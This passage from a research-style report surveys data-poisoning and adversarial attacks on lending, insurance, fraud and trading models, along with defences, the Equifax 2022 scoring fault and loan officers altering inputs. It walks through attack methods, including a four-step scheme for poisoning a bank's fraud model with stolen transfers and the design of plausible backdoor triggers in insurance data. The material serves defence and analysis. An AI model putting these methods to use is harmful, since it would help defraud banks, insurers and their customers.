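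The filters did worse in the tests on real data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM and SEVER to reject 40% of the records, however many were false. At the lowest level of poisoning on the loan data, 252 records were false, so a filter that rejected 1,344 had to discard at least 1,092 genuine loans. Some of the harm therefore came from this setting rather than from the attack. A lender that suspected 2% of its records would not normally discard 40%. But lenders rarely know the true share, and TRIM's excellent results in 2018 depended on knowing it.

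### BayesClean and trusted records

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean that does not need an estimate of the false share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a prediction and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. BayesClean accepts a record whose response is within half a standard deviation of the prediction, flags it for inspection if the distance is up to 1.5 standard deviations, and rejects it beyond that. (The printed formula compares absolute values instead. Taken literally, it would reject a record whose prediction and response are both −2 if the standard deviation is 1.)

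When false records conflict with the genuine ones, the estimated uncertainty grows and the band widens, so BayesClean is less likely to discard genuine records that a distorted model predicts badly. In the tests, it performed about as well as the other defences when few records were false, and better than most when more than 20% to 30% were false, including against stealthy attacks.

BayesClean may discard a lot of honest data, however. The experiments rejected flagged records too, so it kept only records within half a standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed, just 38% of clean records fall within that band. A lender with millions of ordinary loans might tolerate this, but one with 200 loans to farmers would have only about 77 left to learn pricing from. Human inspection of the flagged records would save many of them, but it would take a lot of work.

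Another defence, DUTI, looks for the training records that contribute most to errors on a small trusted set. It did poorly on Boston house prices but performed well on the Lending Club data with 101 trusted loans. The Lending Club result is encouraging for lenders because the trusted reference sample suggested earlier was much larger.

The assumed attacks are less plausible in lending than in some other industries. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify the large shares of false data with the example of sensor networks, where many devices from one supplier have the same weakness. A telematics supplier could corrupt the driving data of a large part of an insurer's customers, but it would not control the recorded claims. A large broker could falsify a quarter of a lender's applications but would not decide the interest rates. To change both the applications and the rates, an attacker would normally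 need access to the lender's own database.

### Poisoning a model of the stock market

Costa and colleagues' attack on logistic regression changes explanatory variables but not responses. They also tested it on 1,250 days of data on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The model used the returns of the previous five days and the trading volume to predict whether the index would rise. The training data covered 375 days, to which the attacker added between 19 and 75 false ones.

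The attack had almost no effect on accuracy. The clean model was right 51.2% of the time, and the average drop was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, which did not tend to grow as the attacker added more days. The index rose on about 52% of the days, so the clean model was no better than always predicting a rise. Because the attack had little accuracy to reduce, the result does not show that market models are hard to poison.

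The predicted probabilities did get slightly worse. Costa and colleagues measured them by logistic loss, which the attack is designed to increase. Always predicting 50% gives an average loss of 0.693. In one split of the data, the poisoned model's average loss on the clean training days was 0.699 with 5% false days and 0.714 with 20%.

They also calculated a ceiling on the total loss that any attack with the same number of records could cause. With 5% false days, the ceiling was only 4.2% above the best attack they found, so even a much better attack could have done little more damage by this measure. A lender would find such a ceiling useful because it does not require guessing the attacker's methods. However, the ceiling is often much looser: on the breast cancer data with the same share of false records, the lowest ceiling was 62% above the best attack.

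On a dataset about American colleges, about 73% of which belonged to one class, accuracy hid much of the damage. With 15% false records, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predicted classes match actual ones, fell to almost zero, the score of a model that puts every case in the same class. Accuracy fell by 18.5 points, which by itself suggests a weakened but still useful model. With loans, accuracy would hide even more, because defaults are much rarer than the smaller class of colleges.

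An attacker is unlikely to have the assumed access to market data, since nobody can add trading days to the public record. The attacker would have to corrupt a firm's own copy or a data vendor's feed, and the firm could check either against another source. In lending, a ring of borrowers could come closer to carrying out this attack, but they would not see the rest of the training data.

### Splitting the data among many models

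Firms can also limit the damage without identifying false records, by dividing the training data among many models and using the median prediction or a majority vote. Each false record then affects only one model, and a few corrupted models cannot move the median far or outvote the rest.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, turn this idea into a guarantee for individual predictions. A fixed rule assigns every record to one of T models, where T is odd. If m of these models predict a value below some limit, then the number of insertions and deletions that cannot push the median above the limit is at least

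R = m − (T + 1)/2.

For example, suppose a lender uses 101 models to predict a borrower's interest rate, and 90 of them predict 12% or less. R is 90 − 51 = 39, so nobody can raise the median above 12% by adding or removing 39 records, whatever those records contain. Editing a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee covers 19 edited loans. It holds for any data distribution and any type of model, even if the attacker knows everything about the lender's system, so the lender does not have to decide which kinds of access are plausible.

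This basic version assumes that a single change can make a model predict anything at all, so R cannot exceed half of T even if all the models agree. To guarantee a prediction against changes equal to 1% of the training records, a lender needs at least two models for every 100 records, so each model can be trained on at most 50. At 4%, each model gets about 12. Even 50 loans are too few to fit a 20-variable scorecard well if only two or three of them defaulted. More data does not help, because the number of changes that make up 1% grows too.

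Hammoudeh and Lowd loosen this limit by counting how many changes each model can withstand. If every one of the 90 models in the example needs at least three changes before it predicts more than 12%, the guarantee rises from 39 changes to 119. They also apply the idea to nearest-neighbour models, which predict the median response of the most similar past records, and to models with overlapping training data. In the best results across several datasets, these methods guaranteed 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupt, and 30% when 4% was. Part of the analysis considers an attacker who can only delete records. A guarantee only keeps a prediction within a range that the user chose, so if the lender accepts a wide range, the guaranteed prediction may still be far off.

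In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) try to improve protection while using fewer models. Ensembles with formal guarantees sometimes need over 1,000 models, and earlier methods usually assign records to models at random or by a fixed formula, which spreads false records evenly. Bena and colleagues instead give each record a risk score based on several signs of poisoning and use the scores to decide which model learns from it, without deleting any records. The final prediction is a majority vote, as in similar ensembles, including one that Mauri and colleagues developed in 2023.

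Concentrating records that look risky in a few models can work better than spreading them evenly. Suppose that 10% of the responses in a dataset are false and a lender trains 21 models. With an even spread, 10% of each model's training data is false. If the lender could confine the false responses to five models, the other 16 would be trained on clean data and could outvote them. But unusual honest customers may also look risky, and if their records all went to the same few models, the majority would have little training data on such customers.

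Bena and colleagues tested their method with different datasets, attacks and shares of false records. They found it more robust than existing ensembles, even with a moderate number of models, provided that the training set was already sufficiently robust. Unlike Hammoudeh and Lowd, they offer experimental evidence without a guarantee.

The attacker in these experiments changes only responses, to make the model miss more cases of one class. At a lender, this could mean recording defaults as repaid so that the next model identifies fewer risky borrowers. An employee in the collections department, or an outside company that manages repayments, might be able to do this. Such access is more realistic than the ability to invent whole loans, although the experiments also assume that the attacker can see the full dataset.

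### Effects on ranks

These experiments measured squared error, logistic loss, classification results or guaranteed ranges for individual predictions, but not whether poisoning changed how the models ranked applicants. Squared error does not show whether the ranking changed, because it also rises when only the overall level of the predictions changes. A rise in error on the Lending Club data could mean that the model overpriced everybody, that it confused safe borrowers with risky ones, or both.

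Jagielski and colleagues published their code, so it would not take much work to calculate RGR between the clean and poisoned models and check whether TRIM restores the original ranking as well as it restores the original error.

The defences can also affect how applicants are ranked. A majority vote among 21 models gives each applicant between 0 and 21 votes, so a lender that ranked 10,000 applicants by votes would have only 22 possible scores and many ties. Taking the median of the models' predicted probabilities avoids most of these ties.

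Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantees protect some rankings indirectly. If 39 changes cannot push one applicant's predicted rate above 12% or another's below 14%, those changes cannot reverse the applicants' order. Applicants with nearly equal predictions usually have overlapping ranges, so the guarantees do little for applicants close to a cut-off.

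## Poisoning experiments on insurance, fraud and trading models

The attacks on loan data were mostly meant to make a model worse for everybody. Fraudsters usually want something narrower, such as a cheap policy for certain customers or a transfer that the bank does not stop. Researchers have tested such attacks on insurance claims and bank transfers. An attack on one insurance dataset succeeded with one false record, while an attack on another failed even with several hundred.

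### One false customer in a health insurance dataset

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors on two insurance datasets in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. Most of the researchers work for Debeka, a German insurer, and the others for the University of Koblenz. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and gradient-boosted trees, planted false records, retrained the models and checked whether the models had learned the planted pattern.

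The health insurance dataset comes from the public site Kaggle, and its original source is unknown. It covers 13,904 customers. The models use variables such as age, smoking, city and job to predict each customer's total claims, which range from 1,122 to 63,770. The typical error was 974 for the trees and 548 for the neural network.

Each planted record combined a fixed pattern with a false claim total of 12,645, chosen to lower predictions. One pattern was heart disease, a home in York and a job as an accountant, planted in the record of a 20-year-old woman who also smoked and had diabetes. A broker could use such a backdoor to sell cheaper policies to customers who fit the pattern and earn higher bonuses.

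Kühlem and colleagues added up to 30 copies of this record to 11,123 training records. A single copy halved the prediction for that customer. To test whether the models had learned the pattern or just that customer's record, they also scored 20 invented customers who shared the pattern but differed in most other ways. The median prediction for these customers fell quickly too. Two other patterns worked about as well. The attack also succeeded when the planted records had only the pattern in common, although the trees' prediction for the original record then fell more slowly.

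The models' overall error hardly changed in any of these tests, so an insurer that compared only the accuracy of the old and new models would not have noticed the poisoning.

One false record was probably enough because the pattern was rare. The 91 cities, 10 disease categories and 35 jobs make 31,850 possible combinations, nearly three for every training record. Few genuine customers, if any, were accountants in York with heart disease, so little in the data contradicted the false record. The rarity also limits the profit, because the broker has to find customers who fit the pattern.

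The model fitted the false record gradually. Each group in a tree had to contain at least 27 customers, and each tree corrected only 22.5% of a group's average error. One false record could therefore remove at most about 0.8% of its own error per tree, but these small corrections added up over at least 129 trees.

### Why the trigger must look like a plausible customer

A backdoor trigger in tabular data consists of facts about a person and has to pass several checks, whereas a trigger in a photograph can be a meaningless coloured square. An age of 200 would stand out. Even an age of 74, which appeared in one of the planted health records, would have failed a simple range check, because the genuine customers were between 18 and 64.

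The values in a poisoned record must also be consistent with each other. A weight of 93 kg and a body mass index of 36 imply a plausible height of 1.61 m, but raising the weight alone could imply an impossible height.

The attacker later needs real customers who match the pattern. A health insurance applicant can understate her weight by a few kilograms, but lying about her age may void the contract. Kühlem and colleagues point out that an attacker therefore has to choose the beneficiaries before planting the backdoor, for example people of one sex in one city with the same disease. One pattern would fit few people, so a profitable attack would probably need several.

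Data preparation can also erase the trigger. Removing duplicates would reduce 30 identical records to one, though one was enough in the health data. The neural network's data preparation also dropped cities and jobs that were only weakly correlated with claims, so a trigger that relied on a dropped city would have no effect. An attacker who can query the model can discover this by trial and error, but an outsider may not.

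### The same attack on car insurance fraud

The second dataset contained real car insurance claims, 923 of them fraudulent and 14,497 legitimate. The models were deliberately set to flag claims readily. On the test data, the trees caught 88 of 92 fraudulent claims but also flagged 639 legitimate ones, so they sent nearly half of all claims for inspection. The neural network's results were almost the same.

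In the fraud experiment, the attacker planted claims labelled as honest, hoping that the model would clear later frauds with the same pattern. It usually took at least 200 copies of a claim to bring even that claim's score below the fraud threshold. When Kühlem and colleagues instead planted varied records that shared the pattern, the tree models barely changed, and the neural network did not learn any pattern reliably even from 1,000 records, equal to 8% of the number of genuine ones. A search found no patterns that worked much better. The models' precision and recall stayed constant throughout.

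The most effective record described a 20-year-old widow with an expensive Mercedes, a make that appeared only three times in the training data. Forty copies changed the neural network's prediction for that exact claim, but it took over 200 to clear similar claims reliably. Adding 200 Mercedes records would raise the make's share from 0.02% to 1.6%. The population stability index would be about 0.07, below the usual threshold for investigation, but a count by make would show a 68-fold increase.

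Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the models' focus on catching fraud made them harder to poison. The models' settings support this. In training, the trees weighted a fraudulent claim about 60 times as heavily as an honest one, and the neural network 16 times as heavily, so each planted "honest" claim had very little influence. The tree model also used at most 56 trees and required at least 170 claims in each group, which left it little capacity to memorize a few odd records.

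They also tested whether simpler models resist poisoning better. Reducing the health model's trees from 41 groups to 10 made it more robust, but shrinking its neural network from 52,291 parameters to 2,641 made no clear difference. In the fraud data, a much more complex tree model was far easier to attack than the original. That test changed several settings at once, so it does not show which one mattered.

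### A doubtful 22% loss of accuracy

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect on insurance fraud detection. They randomly flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of a million claims and trained a random forest. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, which the abstract gives as a 22% reduction. Recall, the share of frauds caught, fell from 88% to 47%, a result Zeng and colleagues repeat.

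The published figures contradict one another. After poisoning, the model reportedly caught 47% of frauds, wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest claims and had a precision of 0.38, meaning that 38% of the flagged claims were fraudulent. These three numbers imply that about 3.5% of all claims were fraudulent. Accuracy should then be

0.035 × 47% + 0.965 × 97.2% = 95.4%,

not 74.5%. To get 74.5%, about 45% of claims would have to be fraudulent, but then precision would be 0.93. The figures for the clean model do not match either, since they imply an accuracy of 99.3%.

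The reported fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.72 is also surprisingly large. If 5% of labels flip at random, a claim with true fraud probability p is labelled as fraud with probability 0.05 + 0.9p. This still rises with p, so a well-fitted model trained on a million claims should rank them almost as before.

Part of the fall may come from false labels in the test data, since the experiment is described as poisoning the data before splitting them into training and test sets. If 2% of claims are fraudulent and 5% of all labels are flipped, false fraud labels outnumber true ones by more than two to one. Even an undamaged model with a true AUC of 0.95 would then appear to score only about 0.63.

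Kure and colleagues do not cite a source for the insurance dataset, and they describe the poisoning both as flipping 5% of all labels and as flipping 5% of fraud labels. They credit their defences with restoring 15% to 20% of accuracy but report no experiment testing them. The methods therefore do not support the 22% figure. Even if the figure were correct, it would measure the effect of false labels, because the attack did not change the explanatory variables.

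### Falsified scans in health claims

A claimant can also deceive a model without changing its training data. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2023), an article in the journal *Risks*, demonstrates this with mammograms. In its scenario, a health insurer uses a neural network to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant, and a claimant wants the higher payment for cancer.

The data came from 116 public images, 64 benign and 52 malignant, plus rotated copies. One attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes tiny changes to each pixel in the direction that most increases the model's error. The other uses a single "universal" disturbance that works on many images. Both could make the network classify benign tumours as malignant, sometimes with higher confidence than its original, correct answer. Stronger changes worked more often but were easier to see.

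This is input manipulation, not poisoning. The article reports a test accuracy of 97% before the attack, with a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 99.76%. Accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The successful examples still show that the attack is possible on such a model. The article recommends checking how sensitive a model is to its inputs and, for scans, looking at the patient's other medical data.

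If the insurer paid the claim and later trained its model on the doctored scan as a genuine case of cancer, the manipulation would become poisoning. The same happens when a bank's fraud model is trained on transfers it wrongly accepted.

### Stolen money that retrains a bank's model

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated this loop with transfers from an Italian bank. The attacker has infected some customers' devices or stolen their credentials, can see their past transfers and can send money in their names. The attack works as follows:

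1. The attacker studies a victim's spending and drafts a transfer with a typical time and amount.
2. A substitute model, which the attacker has trained on other bank data, scores the draft. If it looks fraudulent, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again.
3. The attacker submits drafts that pass. If the bank's model accepts a transfer, the money is gone and the bank records the transfer as legitimate.
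4. The bank retrains its model every week or two on data that include these transfers, and the attacker tries larger amounts.

When the bank's model mistakes a fraudulent transfer for a legitimate one, the bank itself adds the transfer to the training database and labels it legitimate, so the attacker doesn't have to do either. Accepted transfers also enter the victim's history, which the bank uses to calculate explanatory variables such as typical spending. A larger theft can therefore look more normal even before the bank retrains its model.

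The simulations lasted eight weeks and targeted 30 victims at a time. The table shows the average amount stolen by an attacker who increased the amounts quickly. Even an attacker with no knowledge of the bank's model had part of the victims' histories and an older dataset from the same bank, an assumption generous to the attacker.

| Bank's model | Stolen, attacker does not know the model | Victims protected | Stolen, attacker knows everything | Stolen with the new defence, attacker does not know the model |
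|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €347,093 | €4,330 |
| Active learning (analysts label selected cases) | €62,549 | 84% | €279,612 | €54,517 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €871,092 | €36,243 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | €468,046 | €0 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €488,120 | €151,071 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | €1,029,231 | €30,637 |

The false records made up less than 0.05% of all transactions, far below the shares in the loan experiments. Every simulation combined retraining with a plan to steal larger amounts, so the total losses do not separate the effect of poisoning from that of ordinary undetected fraud. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference, except for a neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge, where it nearly doubled the losses.

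Filters for unusual records, including TRIM from the loan experiments, are poorly suited to this attack because the false transfers imitate the victim's normal behaviour. Two anomaly detectors did not consistently help. Paladini and colleagues instead altered genuine transfers to resemble such frauds, selected those the model missed, and added them to the training data labelled as fraud. This stopped most attacks at the first attempt but worked less well once an attacker had got through. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

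The bank's data contained too few real frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones. The attacker's and the bank's data came from the same institution, which probably made the substitute model more accurate than a real criminal's would be.

Zeng and colleagues give figures for slow poisoning from a 2024 experiment on artificial data with two variables. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds of retraining, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen, so a bank that checked only the first ten rounds would have thought the model was safe.

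*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies how to poison models of transaction sequences while keeping their predictions on genuine records the same as a clean model's. The attack changes the model's weights or adds a second output branch. A supplier of ready-made models could do this, but a fraudulent customer could not.

### Models that learn from market prices

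Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, trained a small neural network on Google's daily share price from 2006 to 2014. The network used 30 days of price changes to decide whether to buy or sell, based on the expected price 14 days later.

Zeng and colleagues poisoned a trading model by swapping "buy" and "sell" labels in its training data. They report that the attack chose examples by how profitable each trade would have been, and that swapping 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%. A firm using the model could detect the swaps by recalculating the labels from the prices. An attacker could falsify the prices instead, but each price is the outcome for one training example and part of the input for about 30 others, so this would corrupt both outcomes and inputs.

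Some research described as poisoning of price forecasts is input manipulation. Zeng and colleagues classify a 2016 method by Alfeld and others as poisoning of explanatory variables, but the method alters the recent prices given to a fixed model. The model uses each forecast as an input to the next one, so an early error spreads. Suppose prices are measured as differences from their average, and each forecast is 1.5 times the latest price minus 0.6 times the price before it. Overstating today's price by £1 then raises the next three forecasts by £1.50, £1.65 and £1.58. In tests on natural gas prices, a total change of 10% was enough to create clear spikes or dips in the forecasts for chosen days.

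More recent attacks of this kind work on larger models. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, trained a neural network on 360 stocks from the S&P 500 to forecast the next 20 days from the previous 100. Small changes to the past prices doubled the slope of its forecasts, which could make a stock look like a much better buy. A second network, trained to recognize altered prices, was right only 57% of the time. The attacker needed full access to the model, which Luszczynski suggests malware could provide.

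*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that requires less knowledge. The researchers calculated one disturbance in advance and added it to later market data, where it misled three trading algorithms, including some whose details the attacker did not know. The attacker still had to control the data stream.

Attackers can also manipulate high-frequency trading models through the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell, which these models often use as input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), the attacker changes the order book by placing orders, which requires no break-in, and every trader receives the same data. If a firm later retrained its model on the recorded order book, the misleading orders would enter its training data much as stolen transfers enter a bank's.

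Backdoors in price forecasts are a newer subject. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, dates the first backdoor attack on time-series forecasting to 2024. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes that the attacker can edit the whole training dataset but does not know which model the victim will use. A trigger in the model's recent input data makes it forecast a pattern chosen by the attacker, at a point the attacker also chooses. This attack could affect a firm that trains on a purchased dataset, but the attacker would also have to get the trigger into the firm's live data.

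### What the attacker controlled and which models held up

The experiments required very different kinds of access, and the attacks that needed least access to the firm's systems were not always the weakest:

| Setting | What the attacker had to control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health claim prediction | One or a few training records, including their claim totals | Worked on the neural network and boosted trees |
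| Car insurance fraud | Usually 200 or more training records labelled honest | Mostly failed, especially on boosted trees |
| Mammograms | The submitted scan, and for the stronger attacks the model's details | Fooled the neural network |
| Bank transfers | Victims' accounts and some of their transfer history | Stole least from random forest and active learning, most from the support vector machine |
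| Share-price labels | The firm's stored training labels | Large losses for a small neural network |
| Share-price forecasts | The prices the model reads and full access to the model | Doubled the slope of a neural network's forecasts |

For the health insurance attack, a dishonest broker could supply the false customer but would not normally record the claims. The attack needs low claims, and an accomplice might keep them low by paying for treatment privately. Faking 200 car insurance claims that investigators accept as honest would be much harder.

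No type of model resisted poisoning in every experiment. Boosted trees changed greatly after one false health record but resisted hundreds of false car claims. In the bank simulation, losses with boosted trees were €264,530 without the new defence and zero with it. Logistic regression had largely resisted the five planted rows in the earlier credit experiment, but its losses in the bank simulation were almost four times those of the random forest. The planted rows were already in the training data, whereas each false transfer first had to get past the bank's model, so the ability to detect fraud mattered more in the bank simulation than stability under retraining.

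Model complexity is a more consistent sign of vulnerability to backdoors. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an e-commerce experiment in which complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors and simple ones to attacks that reduced their overall performance. This fits Kühlem and colleagues' results for boosted trees. An insurer can make such trees harder to poison by requiring more customers in each group, but the simplified health models predicted claims less accurately.

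## Corrupted variables in working lending and insurance systems

Researchers who plant false records in an experiment know which ones are false, but a working lender or insurer often discovers false data only after using it to make decisions. Two cases are documented well enough to trace the wrong variable through to its consequences. One is an accidental software fault at the American credit bureau Equifax in 2022. In the other, loan officers at a European bank changed applicants' details until the bank's model approved them. Neither case was an attack on a model's training data.

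### A wrong date at Equifax

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code of its Online Model Server, which calculated credit scores for lenders. The server then began to calculate some date-based variables from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator that took action against Equifax. The scoring formulas had not changed, but they received wrong inputs. Equifax also sold some of the wrong variables directly, so scores that other firms calculated from them may have been wrong too. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* attributes the fault to "test code" that Equifax had put into its live system.

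National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) gives two examples of the affected variables, the number of credit enquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account. A single fault could help some applicants and harm others. If the fixed date were a year in the past, a customer's oldest account would look a year younger than it was, which would normally lower the score. But the server would also miss several enquiries made last week, which would raise the score.

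The server's scores looked wrong fairly soon. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax, the fault produced "unexpected score values", and the company opened an investigation on 22 March, fixed part of the problem on 6 April and fixed the rest on 8 April. Lenders heard about the fault much later. An anonymous source in the credit industry told National Mortgage Professional in late May that Equifax had first notified them about a week earlier, about six weeks after the repair.

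### How many scores moved

Published figures vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Equifax counted people whose scores shifted a lot, while the CFPB counted people whose scores fell. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), from a lawsuit against Equifax, covers anyone whose changed score or variable the company reported to a third party. A letter from three members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2022) repeats figures that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained from lenders.

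| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | People whose score shifted by 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 |
| CFPB | People whose score fell by 10 points or more | Over 600,000 |
| CFPB | People whose score fell by 25 points or more | 139,000 |
| National Mortgage Professional | Mortgage scores from the faulty server | About 88% unchanged, under 9% moved by up to 10 points, under 3% by 11 to 20, under 1% by more than 20 |
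| U.S. Senate | Applicants at one big bank | 18% had wrong scores, with an average change of 8 points |
| *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* | People with any changed score or variable | About 4 million |

Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), by one of the law firms that sued, states that all four million people had their scores lowered. That figure is probably too high, because the settlement also covers people whose scores rose and people whose scores stayed the same although a variable changed. Equifax estimated that scores fell for about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania and 76,000 in New York, which is about 0.39% of each state's population. At the same rate, scores would have fallen for about 1.3 million people nationwide.

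A lender that watched only its average score would hardly have noticed the changes. Even if every change in mortgage scores had been downward and as large as the reported ranges allow, with 40 points for the top group, the average would have fallen by only about 2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 80 points, the population stability index for such a shift is below 0.001, far under the usual threshold for investigation.

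The fault barely changed the overall level of scores, but it moved some applicants a long way in the ranking because their scores changed while those of applicants ranked near them did not. In a batch of 10,000 applicants with bell-shaped scores and the same standard deviation, an average applicant who lost 20 points would drop behind nearly 1,000 others.

### Effects on approvals and prices

Equifax said its initial analysis indicated that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Both can be true, because small errors tend to change prices more often than approvals. If a lender requires a score of 620, a 10-point loss causes rejection only for people whose correct score was between 620 and 629. If it sets interest rates in bands 20 points wide, the same loss pushes about half of all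 affected borrowers into a worse band.

Insurers used the wrong scores as well. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*, lenders and insurers priced some loans and policies higher than they would have with accurate data. Equifax offered to reimburse firms that corrected their customers' rates, and dozens accepted. Because Equifax paid the firms, customers depended on their lender or insurer to correct their rates.

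Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, estimated in *Equifax Coding Error* (1 June 2022) that about 12% of scores based on Equifax data in the affected period might be wrong. Three weeks later, in *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), it told lenders that they did not have to reconsider their approvals. A loan remained eligible even if the borrower's corrected score was below the required minimum, but the fees that depend on the score would be based on the corrected one.

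These rules corrected the price of existing loans but did not help rejected applicants. According to the letter from Congress, some lenders tried to let those applicants apply again. By then interest rates had risen, so applicants approved the second time could still pay more than they would have in March.

### What regulators and courts did

Pennsylvania settled with Equifax for $485,000 in March 2024. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports a similar settlement with New York for $725,000. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million in January 2025, but that fine also covers how Equifax handled complaints about errors in credit files.

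The class action involves far more money. According to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a federal court preliminarily approved a $100 million settlement for about four million people on 17 August 2026. That is $25 each before legal costs if everyone claims, and more if fewer people do. The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to Gibbs Mura. Equifax denies that it broke the law.

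The Pennsylvania settlement requires Equifax to review and test any code that could lower people's scores before using it, and to teach developers to keep test systems separate from live ones. These rules address the cause of the 2022 fault but would not stop data poisoning, because someone who falsifies records doesn't have to change any code.

To measure the damage, Equifax calculated each person's score with and without the fault, which is the kind of comparison that RGR and R*² require. It could do this because the fault had not changed the underlying credit reports. If someone alters the reports themselves, there may be no correct version from which to recalculate the scores.

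### When the error stays in the records

The date fault corrupted the data that models scored, but it was unlikely to harm models later trained on those data. It lasted 22 days, so the affected period would supply about 2% of a training set that covers three years of evenly spread applications. If 12% of the scores from those days were wrong, about 0.24% of the training records would contain an error, usually a small one. A model that a bank retrains every two weeks on recent data would be more exposed, because nearly all of its newest records could come from the affected period.

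According to the CFPB, a second fault in March 2022 duplicated debts in collection (unpaid debts that someone is trying to recover) in the stored files of 46,400 people. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but kept removing duplicates until at least November. While doing so, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

If the model in the earlier loan example counts a debt in collection like a late payment, a duplicate would raise the applicant's predicted probability of default from 8.3% to 14.2%. Any model trained on files from those months would also have learned from the duplicates. The fault duplicated debts that people had disputed, so the errors were not random, and a model might have learned a false relation between the number of debts and default for those people in particular.

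### Disputes as a way to change a credit file

Borrowers can ask a credit bureau to correct their files, and Equifax processes about 765,000 such disputes a month. It usually forwards a dispute to the lender or debt collector that reported the entry. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted that firm's reply without any review in the vast majority of cases, even when it had contradictory information. The CFPB also found that Equifax had no process for considering wider problems with a particular firm's data.

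The CFPB was concerned about mistakes that borrowers could not get corrected, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. If a dishonest lender or an intruder in a lender's systems reported false debts, Equifax would ask that same lender whether the debts were real. The CFPB now requires Equifax to check replies for contradictions and to measure how reliably each firm investigates disputes. If a firm has persistent problems, Equifax may have to remove its data from people's files. This resembles the earlier suggestion that a lender examine each data source separately before retraining.

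Borrowers can also use disputes dishonestly. Equifax (2026) calls attempts to remove accurate but negative information from a credit report "credit washing". In January 2026 it launched a model to detect this and another fraud, loan stacking, in which someone quickly applies for many loans without intending to repay them. The launch suggests that Equifax expects lenders to pay for such a product, but it does not show how common either fraud is.

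Credit washing can sometimes succeed because of a bureau's own failures. The CFPB found that Equifax had in some cases deleted entries whether or not the lender had confirmed them. A successful deletion may help an applicant more than overstating income. In the loan example, removing both late payments reduces the estimated probability of default from 8.3% to 2.7%, whereas overstating income by £20,000 reduces it only to 5.7%.

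Credit washing first changes the data that a lender scores, which moves the borrower ahead of others with the same true history. If the lender grants the loan and later trains a model on the washed file, the training data become false too. If the borrower defaulted, the training data would show a default by someone with an apparently perfect record, and the new model would give slightly less weight to other people's clean records.

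### Loan officers who tried again

Bank staff can change variables more easily than applicants can, because they see how the model reacts. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank granted 116,969 of the loans, and the data cover their repayment until May 2011.

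The bank rated every applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined an external credit score, facts such as age, the applicant's record with the bank, and a financial score based on income, expenses, assets and liabilities. If the rating was worse than a fixed cut-off, the system rejected the application automatically. The loan officer could not overrule the rejection, but could change the inputs and ask for a new rating.

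Officers had a financial incentive to do so. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on the number and terms of the loans they made but not on whether borrowers repaid. The average fee for a successful loan was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a borrower's rating by one step. Officers therefore gained much more from getting an application past the cut-off than from improving the rating of one that had already passed.

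One application from May 2009 shows how a loan officer could change the inputs until an application passed. The customer wanted €4,000 and had recorded debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11. The officer then entered debts of €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The final figure seems unlikely to be the correction of a typing error.

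The officers requested 442,255 ratings in total, or 1.83 per application. A fifth of these ratings were worse than the cut-off, but only 13% of applications failed at the last attempt. This implies that officers tried again after nearly two thirds of failed ratings, compared with 45% of all ratings.

### Correction or manipulation?

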